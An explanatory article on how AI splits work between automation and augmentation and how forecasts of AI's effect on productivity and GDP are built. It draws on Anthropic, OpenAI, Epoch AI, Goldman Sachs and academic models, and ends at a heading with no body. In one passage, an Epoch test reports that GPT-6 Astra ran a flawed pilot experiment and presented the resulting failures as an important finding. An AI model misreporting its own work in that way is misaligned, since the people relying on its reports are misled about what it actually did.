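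Most white-collar jobs mix tasks that AI can automate with tasks that it can augment. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse, who does a fair amount of paperwork. AI might chart patients' vital signs and order the ward's supplies by itself. It might also help her draft discharge instructions and plan the shift, and give her the new task of checking how well an AI system triages patients, but it can't bathe them. AI would then have automated two of her tasks but augmented her job as a whole, because she would have more time for patients.

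The effect on a job also depends on which tasks are automated. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson in which automating the inexpert parts of an occupation leaves a more skilled and better-paid job, while automating the expert parts leaves a less skilled and worse-paid one. If AI types in an accountant's receipts, she can spend more time on tax advice. If AI gives the advice and she types in the receipts, many more people could do her job.

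### One tool, two effects

The same tool can augment a senior employee and automate a junior's task. Suppose a junior accountant drafts a report in five hours at $40 an hour, and a partner checks it in one hour at $100. With AI, the partner drafts and checks the report herself in an hour and a half. The labour cost falls from $300 to $150. If "producing a report" is a single task, AI has augmented it, because a person still does it, but faster. If drafting and checking are separate tasks, AI has automated most of the drafting. The measured split between augmentation and automation therefore depends on where economists draw the boundaries between tasks.

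OpenAI's researchers used to bring technical problems with their experiments to colleagues on other teams. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that AI agents now solve many of these problems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them and worked on improving its systems instead. The agents augmented the researchers and automated part of the support staff's work, and the staff had other work to do.

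OpenAI's staff also seem to regard agents as a partial substitute for colleagues. In response to a hypothetical question in a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### How Anthropic classifies conversations

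The best-known attempt to measure the split is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations, including how the user and the model divided the work. Anthropic distinguishes five patterns, shown here with examples of how an accountant might use each.

| Pattern | Example | Anthropic's label |
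|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Translate this report", and she takes the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | She asks for an edited email, then a less formal version | Automation |
| Task iteration | She and Claude work through a forecast together | Augmentation |
| Learning | She asks how a new tax rule works | Augmentation |
| Validation | She asks Claude to check her own calculations | Augmentation |

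Some conversations fall near the boundary between automation and augmentation. If the accountant suggested some wording for the email herself, Claude might well label the conversation as iteration, and it would then count as augmentation instead of automation.

The mix of automation and augmentation differs with how people use the model. An application programming interface (API) lets a company's own software send requests to the model without anyone typing them. In the September 2025 edition of its report, Anthropic found that 77 percent of business use through its API followed an automation pattern, compared with about half of conversations on its chat site, Claude.ai. In conversations from November 2025, Anthropic found that augmentation had grown to just over half of use on Claude.ai, while automation still dominated API use.

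Part of that gap comes from the form of access, because a program that sends in 500 invoices and stores the results needs no back-and-forth. But a business would also use the API to build a system that works unaided, so the high figure probably reflects some real automation.

The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) adds a score from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than Claude's chat and its office agent, Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code.

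The design of the product seems to matter as well as the capability of the model, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used Sonnet models. If office workers move from chat to agents, the measured share of automation is likely to rise even if their tasks stay the same.

Better-paid work looks more like augmentation, since users put more into the conversation as well as getting more out of it. Anthropic found that in conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as it did for tasks from the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

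### Why a conversation reveals little about jobs

Suppose three people ask Claude to draft an annual report and accept the first version. One is an accountant who will check it and send it to her client. Another is a shop owner who used to pay an accountant to write it. The third runs a small charity that could never afford a report. Anthropic would classify all three conversations as directive, and therefore as automation. But in economic terms, AI has augmented the first accountant, replaced the shop owner's accountant, and given the charity a report it would not otherwise have had.

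A long, collaborative conversation can also displace someone. If a manager spends 13 rounds on a blog post that she would once have commissioned from a freelance writer, the conversation is logged as augmentation even though the writer has lost work. API use can be misclassified in the opposite direction. When an accountant clicks a "draft" button in her usual software, the program may send a single request that looks fully automated, and the log won't include the hour she then spends rewriting the result.

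Researchers can't tell which of these has happened from chat logs alone, because the logs don't show who would have done the work without AI or what that person does now. Anthropic has partly filled this gap by linking the logs of about 9,700 users to their survey answers. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job over the next year.

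Enthusiasts may delegate more, although the result hardly changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude. The people who delegate most may also be handing over work that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. The survey can't test that directly, but respondents worried more about other people's jobs than their own. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent.

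These users are far from typical workers. About 30 percent had computing jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees, and only 12 percent were women. Their optimism is a poor guide to how most office workers would fare if they handed over as much work to AI.

### How much work agents finish alone

The case for full automation depends on how often AI can finish a job without help, and that rate has changed quickly. OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier*, in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates for tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents.

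| Time a person would need | Finished without human help, March 2026 (%) | Finished without human help, October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 | 46 |
| Four to eight hours | 13 | 35 |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of requests to write the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from better choices of task.

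An AI agent that succeeds at 46 percent of tasks automates less than 46 percent of the work if a person has to check every attempt. Suppose a task takes her three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If she does the failed tasks from scratch, the average task takes her about two hours and seven minutes, a saving of 29 percent. At a success rate of 79 percent, it takes her about an hour and eight minutes, a saving of 62 percent, but she still has to check every attempt because she doesn't know in advance which ones will fail. The firm can take her off the task only when failures are rare, inexpensive or easy for software to detect.

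OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

Anthropic uses a different measure for its own research. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. These figures combine automation with augmentation because someone still spends time on each task. They also rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

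Models seem less able to work on their own when outsiders choose the tasks. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

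Someone who didn't know the work would have trouble catching some of the mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

A month later, Epoch tested newer versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

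Accountants seem fairly safe from complete replacement, judging by a test from Surge AI, which sells data for training AI models. The test gives AI agents 50 professional tax assignments that require them to search client records and spot issues the client may have missed. The best model passes 10.8 percent of attempts, where a pass means meeting 95 percent of the requirements. An assignment that falls just short counts as a failure, although an accountant might need only a few minutes to fix it.

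The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges consider an AI agent's work on a real freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index launched, though newer models automate substantially more, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The projects include architecture, animation and audio work, so the index covers much more than ordinary office tasks.

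OpenAI's higher figures are compatible with these results. Its researchers choose what to delegate, know the agents well and do much of their work in code, which they can test by running it. An outside benchmark gives every model the same tasks, including ones that a sensible user would do herself.

Augmentation can grow gradually, while automation arrives in jumps. A report that meets 65 percent of a firm's requirements may save an accountant a couple of hours, but the firm can't send it to a client. Once the output is reliably good enough, she may no longer need to work on it at all. Epoch has already reached this point with basic charts. It dropped the task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues don't mention anyone losing a job as a result.

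### Work that no employee does any more

Surveys of time saved measure augmentation reasonably well, because the workers who save time are still there to report it, but these surveys can miss automation almost completely. Suppose a firm has 100 accountants who each spend four hours of a 40-hour week drafting reports. If AI halves the drafting time, each accountant can report saving two hours. If AI instead takes over all the drafting and the firm keeps 90 accountants for the remaining work, those 90 can truthfully say that last week's work would have taken them no longer without AI, because they did no drafting.

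In the second case, the firm produces the same output with 10 percent fewer hours, so output per hour rises by 11 percent, but the survey records no time saved. It doesn't pick up the saving from the ten accountants who left either, because any who have found other jobs answer about those jobs, and any who are unemployed aren't among the workers whose hours the survey counts.

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) can capture some automation. If an office automates its reports and keeps one accountant to start the system and approve them, she may count the drafting as part of her week's work and report a large saving. But the survey's top answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so she can't report the 400 hours that the whole office used to spend.

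The surveys also miss work that people no longer buy from contractors. In Anthropic's survey, 27 percent of users said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The contractors' own answers don't show the hours they lost either, because AI didn't help them with anything.

Nobody knows how much automated work the surveys miss. Most API use is automation, which suggests they could miss a lot, but many API requests help an employee who is still doing the task, and others produce things that nobody would have paid a person to make. Researchers would do better to compare a firm's output with its total paid hours, including contractors' hours, before and after it installs an AI system.

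### Which kind of AI to favour

ITIF argues that replacing workers raises productivity more than giving them AI assistants, because all the replaced workers can then produce something else. In the accounting example, AI working alone frees 500 hours a month, while an AI assistant frees 167. ITIF also cites an MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7 percent of the labour market, and calculates that automating this share over ten years would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

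That calculation is roughly right if the machines cost nothing and every displaced worker finds equally productive work. But the firm that freed 500 hours also spends $20,000 a month on software and computing, which the economy could have used for something else. If we count the cost of machines as well as labour, the two accounting firms have made the same efficiency gain.

In the middle scenario for 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' model, AI is involved in 12 percent of all the work that people would otherwise do, and cuts the cost of that work by about 36 percent. Total factor productivity then rises by close to 3 percent, however the work divides between augmentation and automation. Solving the model's equations for the two extremes, with no new tasks for people, shows that output per worker rises by between 4 and 5 percent under pure augmentation and by about 13 percent under pure automation.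 ITIF is therefore right about output per worker, but the additional gain from automation comes from giving the economy more machines. Average wages rise by about 4 percent under pure augmentation and fall by about 1 percent under pure automation.

The model may understate the benefits of automation because it assumes that both forms save the same amount per task. An AI assistant can't cut the cost of a report below the cost of the accountant's remaining time. If AI could produce a good report alone for $5, it would save $295, nearly three times as much as the assistant in the example. For routine work that AI does reliably, keeping a person involved just to preserve the task would waste a lot of their time.

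The best-known case for augmentation concerns who benefits and what people will be able to do. In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines built to imitate people weaken workers' bargaining power and concentrate income among the owners of technology. He thinks machines that extend human abilities could create more value in the long run because they aren't limited to doing existing work more cheaply. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that businesses and AI developers put too much effort into automation and too little into tools that create new tasks or help less experienced workers do expert work.

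ITIF responds that cheaper services leave customers with more to spend elsewhere, which creates jobs for the people AI replaces. It concedes that very fast automation could cause problems, but expects AI to spread too slowly for that. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly displaced workers find good new jobs. ITIF's case is strong if they do so within months, but if they spend years unemployed or in worse jobs, much of the extra output is never produced, and the losses fall on them rather than on the software's owners.

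Anyone who favours augmentation would have trouble promoting it product by product, because the same technology can both help workers and replace their work. The tool that helps a partner also replaces her junior's drafts, and the same model can answer an accountant's questions in a chat window or process her firm's invoices through an API. Korinek and colleagues assume that the technology determines which work AI automates, so their model can't be used to test whether steering AI towards augmentation would succeed. Among other measures, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose taxing labour and capital more equally, because the US system taxes employing people more heavily than buying equipment or software. That would reduce the incentive for so-so automation without requiring officials to decide which tools augment workers and which replace them.

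## How forecasts of 7 to 10 percent more GDP are calculated

Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP also start from tasks. Forecasters estimate how much work AI could do, how much of it firms will hand over and how much money that will save, then multiply the three estimates. Nobody can measure these quantities ten years ahead, so the result depends on assumptions, and modest differences between assumptions multiply into large differences between forecasts.

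### Goldman Sachs' 7 percent

In March 2023, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, 2023), a report for the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the forecasters' main assumptions. They looked at 13 of the 39 types of work activity in the O*NET database, across more than 900 occupations, and assumed AI could do these activities up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty. They left out outdoor and physical jobs. They assumed AI would probably replace a worker if it could do at least half of the work in the job, and would help the worker if it could do between 10 and 49 percent. On these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of US workers, help 63 percent and leave 30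 percent unaffected.

The 50 percent cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because a job with 51 percent exposure is hardly different from one with 49 percent. The cut-off matters because workers who keep their jobs produce more, while displaced workers add to output only if they find other work. Goldman Sachs expects them to, because new occupations have historically offset the jobs that automation eliminated.

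Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of output. AI takes over the work of seven, who find equally productive jobs and so add seven units. If the 63 workers whom AI helps each produce 13 percent more, they add another eight. Output rises to 115, or about 1.4 percent a year for ten years, which is close to the 1.5 points a year that Goldman forecasts for US labour productivity. (The 13 percent is chosen to give a similar total and isn't Goldman's figure.)

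If the seven displaced workers never work again, output rises only to 108. But output per employed worker still rises by 16 percent, because 93 people produce those 108 units. Goldman's productivity forecast could therefore come true even if GDP rose by only about half as much.

An extra 1.5 percentage points a year would more than double US productivity growth, which averaged 1.3 percent in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. Over ten years, the extra growth would compound to about 16 percent, more than twice the 7 percent forecast for the world. The global figure is lower partly because Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could automate only 10 to 20 percent of work in emerging economies, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies.

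The bank also discounts its result. In a later article, it put the possible gain in world GDP at up to 15 percent, provided that AI doesn't permanently replace workers and that there is enough capital. It gave two reasons to expect less. Its ordinary forecasts already include some technological progress, so adding the full effect of AI would count part of that progress twice. Productivity growth from other sources has also been slowing. Both are good reasons for a discount, but neither determines its size, so a different judgement could have produced 5 or 10 percent instead of 7.

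The ten years also have no fixed starting date, because they begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI. In the same article, Goldman expected AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027, rising to an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth by 2034. At that rate, it would take about 17 years for GDP to become 7 percent higher than it would be without AI. Goldman noted that the electric motor and the personal computer took more than a decade to raise productivity, and did so only once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them.

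Goldman's more recent comments are mainly about timing. In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, published a year after the original forecast, Briggs said the large effect on productivity would not come until more firms used AI in their regular work. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that by October 2026 Goldman thought AI's current boost to the US economy was nearing its peak. That view is about current growth and does not revise the long-run forecast.

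### Hulten's theorem and the task formula

Many economists instead use a formula from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which applies a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper in an efficient economy, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage cost saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP.

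For example, suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and spends $5 billion on settling insurance claims. If AI cuts the cost of settling claims by 10 percent, the same claims need $500 million less labour and equipment. In competitive markets, labour and equipment that cost $500 million produce about $500 million of value wherever firms use them. The economy can therefore settle the same claims and produce another $500 million of something else. With the same inputs, output rises by 0.5 percent, which is the share of GDP spent on claims (5 percent) multiplied by the saving (10 percent).

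With many tasks, the individual gains add up:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of GDP × percentage cost saving)

Nobody knows the saving on every task, so Acemoglu uses averages. To find the share of GDP that AI affects, he multiplies the share in exposed tasks by the fraction of those tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI. To find the cost saving, he multiplies the percentage saved on labour by labour's share of the cost, because AI doesn't make the office or the furniture any cheaper. The formula becomes:

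TFP gain ≈ exposed share of GDP × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour share

Each step reduces the total, so leaving one out makes the result much larger. Cunningham quotes a 2023 calculation by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 18 percent. This implicitly assumes that firms use AI throughout cognitive work and that none of it is too difficult or expensive to change.

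Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes too, and the multiplication becomes less accurate. The formula also leaves out new products, better quality and any effect of AI on scientific research. Arnon lists the same three omissions as limitations of his own projection. Quality could also get worse. Faster research could eventually matter more than all the savings on existing tasks.

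### Where a tenfold difference comes from

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula but get a result ten times as large:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent

Both figures are for TFP over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. The last column of the table below shows how much each input contributes to the tenfold difference, calculated with logarithms because the ratios multiply.

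| Input | Acemoglu (%) | Aghion and Bunel (%) | Ratio | Contribution to the difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20 | 60 | 3.0 | 47 |
| Share of those tasks profitable to hand to AI | 23 | 50 | 2.2 | 33 |
| Labour cost saving | 27 | 40 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Labour share | 53.5 | 57 | 1.07 | 3 |

The labour share makes little difference, but it explains why people often quote Acemoglu's result as 0.71 percent. His other inputs give that figure with a labour share of 57 percent, the value Aghion and Bunel took from his 2024 version.

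Exposure matters most, and Acemoglu's estimate of 20 percent looks too low. He uses ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, who sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do (none, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all) and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon points out that Acemoglu read these scores as percentages, so he took the middle category to mean that AI could do exactly half of the task. Acemoglu counts only tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left that category out. Arnon includes it and estimates from the same ratings that 40 percent of GDP is exposed.

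Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent has a different weakness. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and co-authors that rates the abilities jobs require instead of individual tasks, and doesn't measure shares of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the GDP share is similar. But white-collar jobs make up only about 62 percent of US employment, so 60 percent comes close to counting all white-collar work as exposed. The other task-based study they cite, by Gmyrek and co-authors, puts exposure in advanced countries at 18.5 percent.

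Forty percent is therefore the best-supported of the three figures for 2023 models. Karger and colleagues note that Eloundou and co-authors rated what GPT-4 could do with additional software. Newer models can do much more, so the exposed share over the next ten years could be considerably higher.

The evidence on how many exposed tasks are profitable to hand to AI is weaker. Acemoglu takes his figure of 23 percent from Svanberg and co-authors, who estimated the share of vision tasks for which US firms would profit from using computer vision (software that interprets images) at current costs, out of all the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping this figure fixed for a decade assumes that AI won't get any cheaper. Computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year. If they keep falling at that rate, Svanberg and co-authors' projections imply that about 50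 percent of the tasks would be profitable after ten years, or about 80 percent if costs halve every year.

Aghion and Bunel are right that the share should rise, but computing is only part of what a firm pays for AI. An insurer also has to connect the system to its claims records, check the output and retrain staff, and those costs may not fall by 22 percent a year. However, a general chatbot can do many tasks without a custom system for each, so it should be profitable more often than computer vision. Neither paper directly estimates the share for generative AI, even though it accounts for a third of their disagreement.

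Acemoglu estimates the labour cost saving at 27 percent by averaging the customer-support and professional-writing trials. Aghion and Bunel get 40 percent because they add the trial in which programmers built a simple web server, and use the larger gain that support agents reached after a few months. The web server was an unusually easy task for AI, so 27 percent is the better estimate for the tools in those trials.

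A ten-year forecast also has to allow for savings to change over time. Arnon expects them to grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Acemoglu thinks later gains could be smaller because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn, whereas harder tasks depend more on context. Allowing for this reduces his estimate to 0.53 percent.

The economists Jones and Tonetti identify a reason why the savings could grow, which a formula based on today's savings leaves out. If firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, they save nothing at first but gain later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has historically been at least 5 percentage points a year. If a machine's cost falls 5 percent a year relative to a worker's, a task that costs the same either way today will cost about 40 percent less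 by machine in ten years.

Multiplying Arnon's 40 percent for exposure, Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent for profitability, Acemoglu's 27 percent for savings and a labour share of 57 percent gives a TFP gain of 3.1 percent. If the profitable share stays at 23 percent, the gain is only 1.4 percent. Both estimates are more plausible than 0.66 percent, but only substantially better or cheaper AI would justify 6.8 percent. Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.7 to 13 percent after ten years.

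They also try a second method that doesn't use the formula. Labour productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points when computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s. If AI has a similar effect, output per hour would be 8 to 14 percent higher after ten years. The comparison helps check whether such gains are possible, but it assumes that AI will matter as much as electricity or computers, which is what they are trying to forecast.

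### How a 3 percent productivity gain becomes 8 percent more GDP

Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out any growth that comes from adding machines. Korinek and colleagues calculate both TFP and GDP in their September 2026 paper, which Anthropic's research institute published. The table shows their three scenarios for the start of 2030, compared with an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
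|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects (%) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work actually done with AI (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Log gain when AI is used | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation (%) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results* | | | |
| TFP (% higher) | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
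| Capital stock (% higher) | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| GDP (% higher) | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (%) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

Their formula for TFP is almost the same as Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, with a labour share of 60 percent, it gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent, but GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mainly because automation draws in capital.

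Suppose an insurer replaces ten claims handlers, who cost $600,000 a year, with computers and software that cost $540,000 a year, and settles the same claims as before. The handlers find other jobs, where they produce $600,000 worth of something else. GDP rises by $600,000. Of that, $60,000 is the insurer's saving, which is counted in TFP as a gain in efficiency, and the other $540,000 is the contribution of the extra machines.

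The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger and capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5 percent to GDP. TFP adds about 3 percent, and slightly lower employment subtracts about half a percent. Together these account for the 8.3 percent increase in GDP.

The result depends on how readily investors supply the capital. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of capital supply of 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by 3 percent when the price firms pay to use capital rises by 1 percent. The table shows how GDP in the substantial scenario changes with this elasticity.

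| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP above the path without AI (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 9.1 |
| Fully elastic | 10.0 |

"Fully elastic" means that investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. The same assumptions about AI can therefore yield forecasts of anywhere from 6 to 10 percent more GDP.

Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high elasticity because investors worldwide can finance computing equipment, and firms can install it within a year or two. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than this elasticity implies. Some economists in Karger and colleagues' survey were more doubtful because power plants and data centres take many years to build. If they are right, the GDP gain by 2030 would be towards the lower end of the range, even if AI improves as fast as the scenario assumes.

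The extra GDP also overstates how much better off people would be. Someone has to save the money to pay for the machines, and computers wear out or become obsolete quickly. GDP counts their replacements as output, even though replacing old equipment only maintains existing capacity.

Korinek and colleagues say that their scenarios aren't predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The substantial scenario is the middle one of three, but not necessarily the most likely. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. The substantial scenario requires that share to reach 12 percent by 2030, a more than eightfold increase in three and a half years.

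The starting figures are rough. The 14 percent is based on how people use Claude, and Korinek and colleagues consider it conservative. The 10 percent is a judgement, which they set below the share of firms that report AI use in Census surveys because those firms use it for only some of their work.

They also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Among the 3,259 who answered every question needed for the model, the median set of answers implied 8.6 percent more GDP by 2030, and the middle half ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The median is close to the substantial scenario, but it only shows what the public expects. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

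AI could also raise GDP by speeding up research. In all three scenarios this effect is small by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues think they probably underestimate it, because their model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason their forecasts stop at 2030.

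### Other estimates, with their horizons and measures

OECD economists have raised their estimates over time. Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025) reports an earlier OECD range of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of extra US total factor productivity (TFP) growth a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates up to 0.9 points. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects a smaller gain in US productivity, 3.5 percent over ten years, in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026).

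| Estimate | What it measures | Horizon | Published figure | Gain after ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnon, Penn Wharton Budget Model | US TFP and GDP | 2035 | 1.5 percent | 1.5 |
| OECD economists, 2025 | US TFP | Ten years | 0.3 to 0.7 points a year | 3 to 7 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD | US TFP | Ten years | Up to 0.9 points a year | Up to 9 |
| Santaniello and Moroz, Oxford Economics | US productivity | Ten years | 3.5 percent | 3.5 |
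| Median economist, Karger and colleagues | US GDP growth from all causes | 2030 | 2.5 percent a year, against a typical baseline of 2.0 | About 5, if the gap lasts ten years and is all due to AI |

The TFP figures must be converted before they can be compared with GDP forecasts, because output per worker rises by about 1.5 times as much as TFP once capital has adjusted, according to the multiplier that Cunningham lists for Aghion and Bunel. The OECD's 3 to 7 percent then becomes roughly 4.5 to 11 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent becomes about 10. J.P. Morgan's figure of 10 percent is within the academic range, near the top, although the bank may have calculated it differently. Arnon assumes that GDP rises only as much as TFP, so his GDP estimate would be higher if he allowed for extra capital.

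Arnon's estimate is low for two further reasons. He uses Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks that firms will eventually automate, although he lets it rise gradually. He also multiplies the long-run gain by an adoption rate, because firms need time to start using the tools. The gain therefore grows from 1.5 percent in 2035 to nearly 3 percent in 2055 and 3.7 percent in 2075.

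Arnon based the adoption rate on computers, the internet and similar technologies, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using by the end of each technology's first decade. By mid-2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, 45 percent of US workers were using generative AI. This is only partial evidence that Arnon's timetable is too slow, because his rate measures the share of profitable tasks for which firms use AI, and most workers who use it do so for only a few tasks.

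Santaniello and Moroz also model adoption separately, but expect it to reach 80 percent of possible uses in most advanced economies by 2040. They expect a long-run gain of 4.5 percent, so most of the gain would arrive within ten years.

Forecasts also differ in how they treat changes in spending as some services become cheaper. If AI halves the price of legal advice and people buy only slightly more of it, they spend less on lawyers and more on things like haircuts and nursing, where productivity grows slowly. Those sectors become a larger part of the economy and hold back average growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues include this effect in a model of 65 US industries. In Arnon's projection, industries that use a lot of AI instead become a larger part of the economy. Because their productivity already grows faster than average, the shift adds a little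 under 0.04 percentage points a year to growth even after adoption levels off. Which projection is right depends on how much more people buy when prices fall.

Some of these estimates reuse inputs from others, so there is less independent evidence than the number of estimates implies. According to Cunningham's summaries, an IMF study of Europe, which found a gain of about 1 percent over five years, took its main inputs from Acemoglu, including the 23 percent figure from computer vision. At the high end, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that AI could raise GDP by almost 30 percent in ten years. They assumed 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year, citing Goldman Sachs among others, so their result shows what such growth would do to the economy but isn't evidence that it will happen.

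Growth in Oxford's scenarios also depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs. In one scenario, AI spreads quickly and mostly helps workers, and world GDP grows by close to 3 percent a year in the 2030s, compared with 2.4 percent in the baseline. In another, productivity rises by a similar amount, but displaced workers struggle to find jobs and cut their spending, so growth averages 2.8 percent. If AI spreads slowly and disappoints, growth is about 2.2 percent.

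The survey by Karger and colleagues combines many of these judgements without relying on a single model. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists forecast US economic growth and, on average, gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Their median forecast for annual growth was still only 2.5 percent, and they cited slow adoption, an ageing population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips. This forecast covers everything that affects growth, so the economists may expect AI to add more than half a point and other trends to offset some of that.

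The economists also forecast growth under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, they gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 under this scenario was 3.5 percent, one percentage point above their main forecast. An extra percentage point a year adds up to about 10 percent more GDP over a decade, so the median economist expects AI this capable to add only about as much as the more optimistic banks expect from generative AI.

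But respondents were very unsure about this scenario, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent growth a year. Even the top of that range is less than half the 15.4 percent growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. This is partly because the survey specified only what AI could do and left respondents to judge how widely firms would use it, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume that people use AI for 60 percent of the work it affects.

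## Why measured savings fall short of the forecasts

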